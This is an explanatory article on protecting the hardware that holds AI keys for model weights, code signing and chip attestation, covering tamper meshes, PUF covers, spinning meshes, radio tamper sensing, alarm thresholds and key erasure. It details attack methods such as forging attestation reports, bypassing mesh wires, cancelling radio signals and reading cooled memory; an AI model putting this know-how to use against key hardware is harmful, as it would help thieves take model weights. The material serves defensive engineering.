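# Tamper-resistant physical security for AI key hardware, with time-delay locks and duress detection

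## What are AI keys, and what does the hardware that holds them have to withstand?

A cryptographic key is a short string of random bits that a computer uses to encrypt or decrypt data, or to sign it so that others can check where it came from. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use keys to protect model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. An AI key unlocks model weights, signs the code or firmware that handles them, or proves the identity of an AI chip.

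A hardware security module (HSM, or "module") is a device that stores and uses keys internally and is built not to reveal them. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, traces the idea to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla proposed a sealed box to manage bank customers' PINs. Banks adopted separate hardware because they expected ordinary operating systems to remain too weak to protect PINs, especially from the banks' own staff. Physical security for a module combines sensors and automatic erasure inside the device with the vaults, locks, guards and staffing rules around it.

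### Why encrypted weights are only as safe as the key

Suppose a developer wants to store a weight file W of two terabytes. A server generates a random data key D of 256 bits, which is 32 bytes, and encrypts the file with it. The server then sends D to a module. The module encrypts D under a root key R, which never leaves the device, and returns the result. Engineers call this step "wrapping" the data key. The server stores the encrypted file and the wrapped key together and deletes its plain copy of D. Writing E for encryption, with the key as a subscript, the storage system now holds two things:

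E<sub>D</sub>(W) and E<sub>R</sub>(D)

To load the model, a server sends the wrapped key back to the module. The module checks that the server has permission, uses the root key R to recover D, and returns D over a protected channel. The server then uses D to decrypt the file. An attacker who copies the encrypted file and the wrapped key learns nothing useful without D or R, but one who also has R can recover D and decrypt the weights.

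Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the same procedure for the company's customers. One key-encrypting key can protect many data keys, and Google's key service accepts at most 64 kibibytes of input at a time, so a large file never passes through it. Bigger systems add more layers of keys between the data and the root key, which is at the top of the hierarchy and encrypts the others.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a white paper on running models inside protected hardware, points out that encrypted weights can be kept in less secure places, such as ordinary cloud storage. But the secrecy of two terabytes of weights then depends on a 32-byte key. A developer can watch for terabytes leaving its network or cap the rate at which data can leave, but neither measure does much to protect a key that would fit on a slip of paper. *Securing AI Model Weights*,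 from the policy institute RAND (2024), makes this point about side channels, the unintended signals that electronics give off through power use, radio emissions or sound. Many experts think such signals are too slow to leak a whole set of weights, but they can leak the key that decrypts them.

An attacker who already has copies of the encrypted file and its wrapped data key can still decrypt them with the stolen root key after that key has been replaced.

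Keeping the root key inside a module, however strong its casing, also doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who gains authorization to use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a key service, decrypting weights requires authorization rather than knowledge of the key. In their example, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, edits the access policy and asks the service to decrypt the weights. The attacker gets the weights even though the root key never leaves its hardware.

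### Three kinds of key and what a thief gains from each

A thief who has a weight-encryption key and a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the model. The thief then needs only enough computing power to run it, and the developer cannot monitor or limit its use or recall the copy.

Someone who steals a code-signing key can produce software that other machines accept as the developer's own. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that malware in a widely used open-source library had infected two employees' devices. The attackers reached source code repositories that contained signing certificates for the company's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12, because a fake app could otherwise have appeared to come from OpenAI.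 The attackers did not have to open a device, because the signing material was stored where a remote intruder could reach it. A hardware module is meant to prevent that. Stolen keys have been misused in other cases, and RAND counts hundreds of malicious programs that used signing keys stolen from Microsoft. For model weights, the dangerous key to lose is one that signs the program or firmware that loads them. If a server accepts any loader with a valid signature, a forged one can decrypt the weights as usual and then copy them out.

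A chip-identity key proves that a processor is genuine and shows what it is running. Manufacturers use it in trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the rest of the machine. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a report of its hardware and software, and the owner of the secrets checks the signature before sending any decryption key. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the key service releases the data key for the weights only after verifying such a report. Anyone who can forge the report can therefore obtain the data key.

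Researchers have shown that such forgery is possible. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software. AMD derives a different signing key from that secret for each firmware version, so that breaking old firmware should not endanger newer versions. With the root secret, Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any version. A separate attack, TEE.fail, also extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Its discoverers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said the stolen keys also undermined the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips, so that an attacker could run AI workloads without protection while claiming they were protected.

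### Evidence, resistance, detection and response

Engineers distinguish four ways hardware can deal with a physical attack. Steve Weingart, who worked on secure hardware at IBM, listed them in his slides *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (1999) and explained them at more length in a survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*.

Tamper resistance makes entry slow or difficult. Weingart compares it to a bank vault and gives the example of a cash machine whose outer case and inner cash box are both made of inch-thick steel. Resistance alone has two weaknesses. Thieves can take the whole device, as they have done by dragging cash machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. The owner may also never learn of the loss if a careful intruder replaces the material he removed.

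Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find. Weingart mentions brittle seals and a white paint that bleeds red when cut. Such materials can reveal very small intrusions, but they don't prevent them, and they are useless unless someone inspects the device on a schedule.

Tamper detection means sensing an attack while it happens. A module may use temperature, radiation and voltage sensors, or a tamper mesh, which is a pattern of fine conductors around the device that sets off an alarm when broken. Tamper response is the automatic action that follows. It can be a siren if guards are nearby, but for an unattended device it is usually zeroization, which means erasing the keys from memory so that nobody can recover them. Weingart's survey treats detection and response together, as a burglar alarm, but either can fail without the other. A sensor may miss the intruder,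 or it may fire when the circuit that should erase the keys no longer works.

Erasure protects keys better than it would protect cash, because the owner can keep a backup of a key elsewhere. Destroying the copy under attack causes some downtime but keeps the key from the thief. Because keys are easy to copy, however, a thief can also read one out and leave the device in place, apparently untouched.

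A vault is part of what Weingart calls environmental security, the protection a device gets from its location, including guards, cameras, badge readers and access rules. It mainly protects the device by delaying attackers. The delay is useful when it is longer than the response time, which runs from the alarm to the arrival of people who can stop the attack. A vault also keeps people from reaching the module unobserved and makes the whole device harder to remove.

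Weingart illustrates layered security with a room of safe-deposit boxes. The room has steel walls, an alarm and a good lock, and each box has its own lock. A burglar who gets through the wall must still break into the boxes one by one, and a customer allowed into the room can open only the box that matches his key. A module in a vault works the same way, because permission to enter the room does not include permission to use the root key. Weingart cautions that two layers requiring different tools and skills are harder to defeat than one, but not necessarily twice as hard.

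### The physical threats

Five physical threats shape the design of this hardware. They differ in how much time, equipment and legitimate access the attacker has.

The hardware has to withstand *a brief unsupervised visit*, in which someone with a reason to be in the room is alone with the device for a few minutes. Anderson regards the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent, because an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks send a guard with the engineer, but the guard seldom understands what the engineer is doing. The visitor does not have to be technical staff. RAND cites a case at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, where attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

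In a *rapid forced entry*, the attackers accept that an alarm will sound and try to finish before help arrives. At a data centre in Chicago, intruders incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. States can do the same on a larger scale. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, according to RAND, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Delay helps little in such a case, because nobody is coming to stop the attack.

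An attacker who steals a module and takes it to their own laboratory no longer faces guards or vault walls, and can work on it for weeks with drills, acids, probes and microscopes. The module then has only its own defences and battery power. RAND's researchers think that probably only large organisations develop the skill to defeat security hardware this way. Anderson gives a reason to doubt this, at least for small chips such as those in smartcards. Anyone can rent a focused ion beam workstation, which cuts and rewires circuits at nanometre scale, for about a hundred dollars an hour, although people who know how to use one are scarce.

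A *corrupt insider* has legitimate access and wants to abuse it. The Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than 20 years. Banks guarded against this risk by splitting a module's master key into two or three parts and giving each to a different department. Anderson found that staff often undid the protection for convenience. In one case, a dishonest engineer persuaded managers to type their parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke.

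A coerced custodian is an honest key holder acting under threat. RAND notes that coercion takes few resources, since even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives, and that attackers can also threaten friends and family. Russia, for instance, has faced accusations of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Sensors and steel do not help, because the module receives a valid credential from the right person and nothing in the transaction shows that the person is being coerced.

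### Grading attackers and defences

When IBM launched a module called the 4753 in 1991, its engineers proposed a classification of attackers that people still cite. Class 1, "clever outsiders", are intelligent but know little about the system, have only moderately sophisticated equipment, and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training, may have access to most of the system, and often have good instruments. Class 3, "funded organizations", can assemble teams of specialists with the best analysis tools, and may recruit class 2 attackers. A typical microcontroller should stop class 1 attackers, and the early 4753 should stop class 2. IBM designed its successor, the 4758, to stop class 3.

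Anderson considers the scheme somewhat dated because class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment, and class 3 now includes commercial competitors and university research groups as well as national laboratories.

RAND's five security levels rate a whole organisation's defences by the strongest attacker they can probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible each of 38 ways to get at a model's weights would be for attackers of different strengths.

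| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers running untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and the organisation's own insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

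The experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

A module that can defeat a class 3 attacker does not by itself bring its owner to SL4 or SL5. RAND stresses that investment against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. An attacker could steal a single forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server without having to break into the module.

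### What a module cannot protect

A module can take in software, or a digest of it, and return a signature without releasing the signing key. Weights are different because the model has to run, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that this computation needs full access to the decrypted weights. They judged homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, not yet mature enough for AI models at the necessary scale and speed. So the module must at some point release the data key. Terabytes of unencrypted weights then sit in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run the model, where TEEs rather than the module have to protect them.

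Weights are also unencrypted earlier, from the end of training until someone encrypts them, unless training takes place inside protected hardware. RAND's researchers recommended that industry develop HSM-like devices with an interface designed for machine learning, so that developers could meet SL5 while keeping models in production use. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest the more modest precaution of keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights. This gives an intruder fewer chances to request a decryption, but it doesn't protect weights that a server has already loaded.

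## How does a security module notice that someone is breaking in?

Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes the first banking modules as small computers in strong metal boxes, whose only sensors were switches under the lid. Manufacturers ran the key memory's power supply through these switches, so lifting the lid cut the power and destroyed the keys. Maintenance crews wiped the keys every time they changed a battery, and the bank's custodians then had to reload them. This was a nuisance, but it let the bank hope that only its own trusted staff ever controlled the keys.

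### From lid switches to solid blocks

Attackers could avoid triggering a lid switch by cutting through the side of the case. Second-generation modules added photocells to detect light entering the case and tilt switches to detect movement. Neither helped much against maintenance engineers, who had a good reason to open the case.

By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core, so engineers no longer had a reason to open it. The core held the sensors, processor, key memory and alarm circuits. Designers potted it, meaning they cast it in a solid block of hard, opaque epoxy. Getting in now required cutting or drilling, which the guard accompanying the engineer might notice.

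Potting a module in epoxy slows an attacker and preserves marks of tampering, but it doesn't detect anything, so the block itself needed a sensor. Anderson writes that scraping off the sticky epoxy takes only patience, although in theory it should wreck the components underneath. The attacker may not need to expose much, because someone who can watch a single bit of the data throughout a computation can recover the key of most common ciphers.

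### Wire, ink and mesh

IBM had built a tamper sensor by the mid-1980s, for a prototype called µABYSS. Its engineers wound fine wire loosely around the device as they embedded it in epoxy, and connected the wire to a sensing circuit. The wire was nichrome, an alloy with high electrical resistance. Milling, etching or burning through the epoxy was supposed to break the wire, which would trigger the circuit to erase the keys.

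A conductor can reveal more than a clean break. Take one of length L with a resistance of r per metre. Its total resistance is

R = r × L

and the circuit monitors R continuously. If an attacker cuts the conductor, current stops and R becomes effectively infinite (an open circuit). If a metal tool joins two points that lie a distance x apart along the conductor, the current skips that stretch and R falls by r × x (a short circuit). Damage that thins the conductor without cutting it raises R slightly.

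Small changes in a mesh's resistance are hard to detect. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) considers an attacker who shorts out a 5 mm × 5 mm patch of a 100 mm × 100 mm mesh. The patch is 0.25% of the mesh's area, so the resistance changes by about 0.25%. To detect that, the circuit must measure with at least nine bits of precision, or 512 steps, and temperature changes must not shift the resistance by a similar amount.

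Weingart recommends two ways to enlarge the signal. Using a high-resistance conductor means that damage to a short stretch changes R measurably. Folding the wire back over itself, or winding several strands in parallel, places electrically distant parts of the wire next to each other. If two touching strands are a third of the total length apart along the conductor, shorting them removes a third of R, whereas shorting neighbouring turns in a simple coil would remove the resistance of only one turn.

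The µABYSS wire had a different weakness. An attacker who wore the epoxy away slowly enough could expose the wire without breaking it, then connect a bypass around part of it. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov showed that wires in epoxy can fail to protect a chip. He exposed one that was live and battery-powered.

In the 4753, IBM replaced the wire with a membrane printed with conductive ink, combined it with a metal shield, and surrounded it with a more durable material of similar chemistry. Narrow printed lines are harder than wire to find without breaking them. An ordinary printed circuit board would have been cheaper still, but Weingart rates it lower. Its copper lines run at regular intervals on a flat, rigid surface, so an attacker can easily locate one and solder on a wire that feeds the sensing circuit a false reading. A flexible sheet makes the lines less regular and can wrap a package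 of almost any shape.

The 4758, released in August 1997, took these ideas further. IBM wanted it to meet the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices, but Weingart writes in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security* that the company's older designs "were not good enough, or were not manufacturable". The new membrane had four overlapping zigzag patterns of conductor. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) explains that the sensing circuit detects opens, shorts and changes in conductivity within each layer, and accidental connections between layers. An attacker who gets past one layer has to repeat the work at the next, while the layers already passed may still be active.

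The conductors in the 4758 contain no metal and closely resemble the material around them. This makes them hard to see, and hard to connect a wire to. It also removes the attacker's most useful tool, which is a method that dissolves or cuts the potting and leaves the conductor alone. Where the two materials share the same chemistry, a solvent that removes one attacks the other. The polyester sheet that carries the lines adds a mechanical trap, because its surface is uneven under the hard potting and a cutter is likely to go too deep. (Anderson describes the sheet as urethane.)

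IBM's engineers folded the sheet around the electronics like gift wrap. A normal connector would have left an opening, so they ran power and data through a thin flexible cable that passes between the folds. They potted the package and enclosed it in a grounded metal shield, which reduces interference from outside and stray signals from inside. Anderson describes the shielding as inside the membrane, where nobody can cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna. IBM's cutaway drawing shows both an inner cover beneath the membrane and a metal shield outside the potting, so the two accounts may refer to different parts.

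How fine a mesh must be depends partly on what tools can pass through it. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the envelope that the company Gore makes for IBM's later 4765. Its layout varies from one device to the next, and the lines on its most sensitive layer are no more than 0.3 mm apart. A rival module from HP Atalla had a much coarser mesh, a single loop of tracks 1 mm wide in two covers clamped tightly together. Prying the covers apart released the pressure on the circuit board and opened several contacts. Versions of the HP module still earned certificates at the standard's two highest levels, so a buyer can't learn from a certificate how small a hole the mesh will detect.

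### A cover that generates the key

All these enclosures depend on a battery, because the sensing circuit and the memory that holds the keys need power even when the module is in a crate. The battery adds weight, narrows the range of safe temperatures and rules out long storage, and the keys are lost when it runs down. IBM specifies the 4765 for operation only between 10 and 35 °C, and suppliers typically ship such devices by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs.

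Immler and colleagues removed the need for a battery by ensuring that no key exists while the power is off. Their cover is a physical unclonable function (PUF), an object with tiny manufacturing differences that a circuit can measure and convert into a key. Here the circuit measures capacitance, the amount of charge that two nearby conductors store for a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the width of the conductors and the gap between them, neither of which a factory can reproduce exactly.

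The cover is a flexible circuit board less than a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen transmitting electrodes cross sixteen receiving electrodes to form 256 measuring points, with 12 micrometres of plastic between the two sets. Each point consists of about 1,800 overlaps between tracks. Grounded layers above and below keep out interference.

Capacitance also varies gradually across a whole factory panel, and an attacker might predict that pattern. The circuit therefore subtracts the readings of neighbouring points from each other. This cancels the variation they share and leaves 128 differences, each largely random.

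At the factory, the module measures these differences, derives a key from them and encrypts its secrets with it. It then discards the key and stores only "helper data" for correcting later measurement errors. At each start-up, the module checks the tracks for open and short circuits, measures the differences again, uses the helper data to rebuild the same key, and decrypts its secrets. While the module runs, the same electrodes detect tampering, and an alarm erases the decrypted material. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change, the module can no longer rebuild the key, and the stored secrets stay encrypted.

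The amount of randomness in each difference depends on how far the covers vary and how finely the circuit can measure. If the differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the module sorts them into bins of width Δ, each one yields approximately

H = log<sub>2</sub>((σ / Δ) × √(2πe)) bits

Across 115 covers, Immler and colleagues found σ to be 29.6 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). The noise in a single reading was 1.7 femtofarads. They made each bin 6.58 times as wide as the noise, or about 11.3 femtofarads, which gives 3.45 bits. Averaging ten readings reduced the noise enough to narrow the bins to 3.4 femtofarads, which gives 5.2 bits. Under ideal conditions, the whole cover provides about 128 × 5.2 = 665 bits, well above the 256 bits of a typical key. Measuring the cover takes 0.38 seconds.

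At room temperature, up to 0.1% of the values still fell into the wrong bin. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one start-up in eight will have at least one wrong value among the 128. Without error correction, the module would often lock out its owner.

A drawback of error correction is that a scheme that repairs noisy values can also repair a few that an attacker has damaged. Immler and colleagues calculated that an attacker who destroyed one point and learned all the values around it would still lack about 3.1 bits, equivalent to roughly nine equally likely guesses. The design therefore relies on a hole disturbing several points at once, and on a separate check for broken tracks. Tracks and gaps are each 100 micrometres wide, so a drill 300 micrometres across cannot pass without severing a track.

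The team also attacked covers physically and tested them under environmental stress, and reported that the results supported the design. They limited their claims to holes of at least 300 micrometres because, they said, thinner micro-drills and probes are too short to reach a chip several millimetres below. They did not assess chemical solvents, which they said were beyond their expertise. Once the module is running, the key is in its memory, so the live sensors have to be as good as those of a battery-backed device.

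*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses this type of enclosure for AI chips, which would be open to tampering if their safeguards stopped working when the power was off.

### A mesh in constant motion

Götte and Scheuermann designed their inertial HSM to give strong protection without fine manufacturing. A coarse, cheap mesh spins at high speed around a stationary computer. An attacker must either work on the mesh while it moves or stop it, and a sensor on the rotor detects any attempt to slow it down.

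That sensor is an accelerometer, of the kind that car makers use. An object moving in a circle of radius r at angular speed ω experiences an acceleration of

a = ω<sup>2</sup> × r

At 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and a radius of 10 cm, the centripetal acceleration is about 1,100 metres per second squared, or 110 times normal gravity. It is proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the rotor's speed cuts the reading to a quarter. A sensor on the motor or the shaft would be worse, because an attacker could interfere with it from outside or cut the shaft so that the motor kept turning while the mesh stood still.

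The same formula rules out a person spinning along with the mesh to work on it by hand, because humans can tolerate only about 20 times normal gravity for a few seconds. The attacker would have to use a rotating robot that matches the mesh's speed. To stay over the same 5 mm spot for ten seconds, its speed could be off by no more than 0.048 rpm at 1,000 rpm, or about 50 parts per million. The robot would also have to cut a large opening rather than drill a small hole, because the computer inside does not turn with the mesh.

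The prototype had a mesh made of ordinary circuit boards, a hobby drone motor, and room inside for a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the rotor, and infrared light carried its data. The prototype exceeded 1,000 rpm when clamped to a workbench, although it vibrated. Götte and Scheuermann raised the speed in steps and compared the accelerometer's readings with the formula. The readings matched it closely after they corrected for the sensor's fixed errors. The largest relative error they report is 8%, at 95 rpm, which is far below working speed.

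This test shows that the rotor can sense braking. The claims about resistance to attack and the expected rate of false alarms are based on calculation. Götte and Scheuermann argue that ordinary shocks are too weak to cause a false alarm. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at about 0.3 times gravity, while the sensor registers about 100 times gravity in normal running. A worn bearing or a failed power supply is a more likely cause of lost keys. They estimate that a motor drawing 10 watts would run for ten hours on a large laptop battery.

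The shaft is the obvious weak spot, because it has to pass through the mesh and the mesh moves slowly near the axis. The paper proposes a second, independently spinning disc to guard the opening, but the prototype leaves the opening exposed. The paper also describes an attacker who opens the accelerometer with a laser synchronised to the rotation and glues its moving part in place. Shielding the sensor and varying the rotation speed should make this harder.

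Rotation also makes the module easier to cool. The mesh only has to sweep over each point once per turn, so it can have gaps that let in air. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a processor sealed behind 5 mm of heat-conducting epoxy could give off only about 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 watts under a conventional cooler.

### Radio waves inside the case

Wrapping a whole server in a mesh would be expensive. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that instead monitors the space inside a metal case. One antenna transmits a radio signal, which bounces off the walls and components, and a second antenna receives the echoes. Anything that enters the case changes the echoes. A trusted person first records a reference measurement with the case intact, and the system compares each new measurement with it.

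The comparison runs over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. If A is the strength of the received signal at one frequency in the reference, and B its strength now, the difference is

d = 1 − 2AB / (A<sup>2</sup> + B<sup>2</sup>)

This is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. If the signal doubles, for instance, d = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The same proportional change gives the same d whether the signal is weak or strong, so faint frequencies still count. The system averages d over all frequencies and compares the result with its alarm threshold.

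To simulate attacks, the team had a robot lower metal needles through pre-drilled holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a 0.1 mm thick needle once it was 16 mm deep. Adding a circuit board or a sheet of radio-absorbing material weakened the signal but did not hide the needle. The radio field is weak near the walls, and in one test a 0.3 mm needle did not noticeably change the readings until it was about 10 mm inside.

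Tampering is harder to detect in a working server, because its fans turn and its temperature rises and falls. Staat and colleagues switched the processors of a Dell server between idle and full load for ten days, in cycles of about three hours, while the robot inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm. Beforehand, they recorded 300 measurements of the untouched machine and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with laboratory equipment, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than five dollars.

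There were no false alarms in the tests behind those figures, but only because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to exclude every normal reading they had recorded. All 117 positions were also in the part of the server that the two antennas covered well. Elsewhere the needle had little effect, and the underside of the main circuit board, close to the bottom of the case, would probably be open to attack.

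The team listed several attacks they had not tried. A plastic needle carrying a very thin wire would disturb the radio waves less than a metal one. An attacker who knew the system could aim for its blind spots. The team also had not drilled into a live machine or tested the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping. Unlike the PUF cover, the radio needs constant power, and the owner has to treat any interruption as a possible break-in.

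A further attack uses the radio itself. Someone who has built a copy of the machine can measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit the opposite change while inserting a needle into the real one. The receiver would pick up

reference + normal drift + needle − needle + noise

and the intrusion would vanish from the measurement. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, countered this with a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer. Each reflector can switch between two states, which changes how the waves travel through the case. The effect of the needle then depends on the setting of the panel, and an attacker who does not know the setting cannot prepare the right signal.

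They recorded the effect of a 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm deep at 250 positions, then calculated how well an injected signal could hide it. An attacker who knew the panel's setting could cancel much of the needle's effect. Without the setting, an attacker could only transmit an average over many settings, which concealed fewer than 10% of insertions at the frequencies where the panel had most influence. Security now depends on keeping the setting secret, rather than on the difficulty of copying the machine. Because the attack was only calculated, it does not show how well a real transmitter outside the case would perform, though the calculation favoured the attacker by assuming that the signal reached the receiver undistorted.

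The panel also helped detection in a narrower band, which matters because a system that transmits across 7 gigahertz may break radio regulations. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues missed no insertions with the full bandwidth, but missed 77% with a 20-megahertz band and a fixed panel setting. At the same frequency, the miss rate with random settings ranged from 36% to 70%. They found that they could pick a good setting, without simulating any attack, by making the received signal as weak as possible. Such a signal is weak because many echoes cancel each other out, and a small disturbance disrupts that cancellation.

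### Setting the alarm threshold

Every sensor described here produces a number, and someone has to decide how large a change should count as an attack. For a module that erases its keys, a false alarm destroys them and a missed attack may expose them. Smith and Weingart note that cold storage or a mishandled battery change would trigger the 4758, and that a device cannot easily wait to see whether an attack succeeds before it responds. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. IBM designed a procedure for restoring such devices but decided not to offer it, because nobody could reliably tell an untouched module that had erased itself from one that an attacker had opened and rebuilt.

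A simple model shows how the two kinds of error are connected. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second, with random noise that follows a bell curve, and that a particular intrusion raises the reading by six standard deviations of that noise. The threshold alone then decides both error rates:

| Threshold (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms per year | Chance of missing the intrusion in one reading |
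|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 43,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 5 | about 9 | 16% |
| 6 | about 0.03 (one in 32 years) | 50% |

A false-alarm rate that sounds tiny for a single reading can be far too high for a device that takes 31 million readings a year. Only the highest threshold in the table has a low enough rate for a module meant to run for a decade, but it misses this intrusion half the time.

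Averaging several readings reduces the noise. When Immler and colleagues averaged ten, the noise fell to less than a third of its original level, close to what theory predicts for independent readings. The designer can then lower the alarm threshold without causing more false alarms, but the sensor takes longer to react, and a fast attacker may use that time.

Averaging works less well against disturbances that are not random noise. Weingart gives the example of a piezoelectric sheet, a plastic film that generates a voltage under pressure. It can react to harmless vibration and miss a slow puncture, so a single alarm threshold may allow both errors.

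Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured the effect of an ordinary disturbance, a cooling fan. They first set the threshold, with the fan off, to the largest deviation they had seen in the untouched computer. They switched the fan on, then raised the threshold to allow for it. They repeated the test with a panel setting chosen to keep the signal as steady as possible while the fan ran.

| Panel setting | Fan | Threshold set with | False alarms | Missed insertions |
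|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan | Off | Fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan | On | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan | On | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, turning on the fan made the original threshold useless, because five out of six readings of an untouched machine set off the alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but insertions were then missed at about 190 of the 250 positions, up from about 60. The chosen setting avoided most of these errors because it reduced the disturbance from the fan.

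Even so, at a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per reading, a module that took one reading per second would wipe its keys in under a minute, on average. The zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers counted false alarms on the same untouched readings they had used to set each threshold. Showing that a sensor gives fewer than one false alarm in ten years would take far more readings, under all the conditions the module will meet in service.

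## How does a module erase its keys before an attacker can read them?

Once a sensor has raised the alarm, the module has to destroy its keys before the intruder can reach the memory that holds them.

### The response in the IBM 4758

The 4758 keeps its secrets in static RAM (SRAM), a type of memory that holds data only while it has power, and backs it with the same battery as the sensors. Smith and Weingart describe what happens when a sensor fires:

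1. The circuit switches the memory's power connection from the supply to ground. Engineers call this "crowbarring". It drains the charge that holds the data, instead of leaving it to fade.
2. At the same time, the circuit puts the memory's data, address and control lines into a high-impedance state, in which almost no current can flow. Otherwise, current from neighbouring chips could enter through those lines and keep the memory alive.
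3. The circuit holds the rest of the device in reset, so the processor cannot run.

Even when the signal lines are isolated, an attacker can keep a memory powered through its own supply. Mahmod and Hicks (2022), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, did this with ordinary chips, many of which power their internal memory and their processor separately. If the attacker maintains the memory's supply while the rest of the chip restarts, the memory's contents survive.

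The IBM 4758 erases its keys without using its processor. A program could overwrite the keys with zeros only if the processor had power, a steady clock and working software for long enough to finish, and an attacker might take away any of these. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) judged in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that a software response would be unreliable and too slow.

In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025) froze programmable chips by suddenly lowering their supply voltage. This stopped the clock but left the data in place, where they could read it. Erasure logic that depends on the clock cannot act once the clock has stopped. They proposed a clearing signal that works without the clock, as the 4758's crowbar does.

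Crowbarring does not work on flash memory, which keeps its data without power. Dyer and colleagues point out that no module can guarantee it will have enough power to erase flash during an attack. The 4758 therefore encrypts what it stores there, using a key held in the battery-backed memory. An attacker who destroys the module can read the flash chips but finds only encrypted data.

### How long memory keeps its contents

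An SRAM cell stores a bit as one of two stable states of a small transistor circuit. After the power goes off, the state survives for a while as electric charge, which leaks away. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate the survival time as

t ≈ C × ΔV / I

where C is the cell's capacitance, ΔV is the drop in voltage that loses the bit, and I is the leakage current. Leakage falls steeply as a transistor cools, so a cold chip remembers for longer.

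Sergei Skorobogatov measured these times for eight SRAM chips made between 1987 and 2000. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, wrote a test pattern to each chip, cut the power, waited, and counted the bits that had survived. He did this with the power pin connected to ground, as in a crowbar, and with the pin left unconnected. Four of the chips show the range at room temperature:

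| Chip | Standby current | Retention, pin grounded | Retention, pin unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, 1989 | 1 nA | 3.5 s | 13.1 s |
| Samsung, 2000 | 9 nA | 1.4 s | 4.6 s |
| Hyundai, 1998 | 384 nA | 0.065 s | 0.206 s |
| NEC, 1987 | 1,697 nA | 0.012 s | 0.037 s |

Grounding the pin shortened retention by a factor of two to five across the eight chips. The choice of chip mattered far more, since the Toshiba kept its data about 300 times as long as the NEC. A low standby current makes the battery last longer, but it also means low leakage, so the chips that best suit a battery-backed module also lose their data most slowly.

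The attacker does not need every bit. Suppose 13 bits of a 128-bit key have flipped and the attacker does not know which. The number of possible keys is

128! / (115! × 13!) ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>

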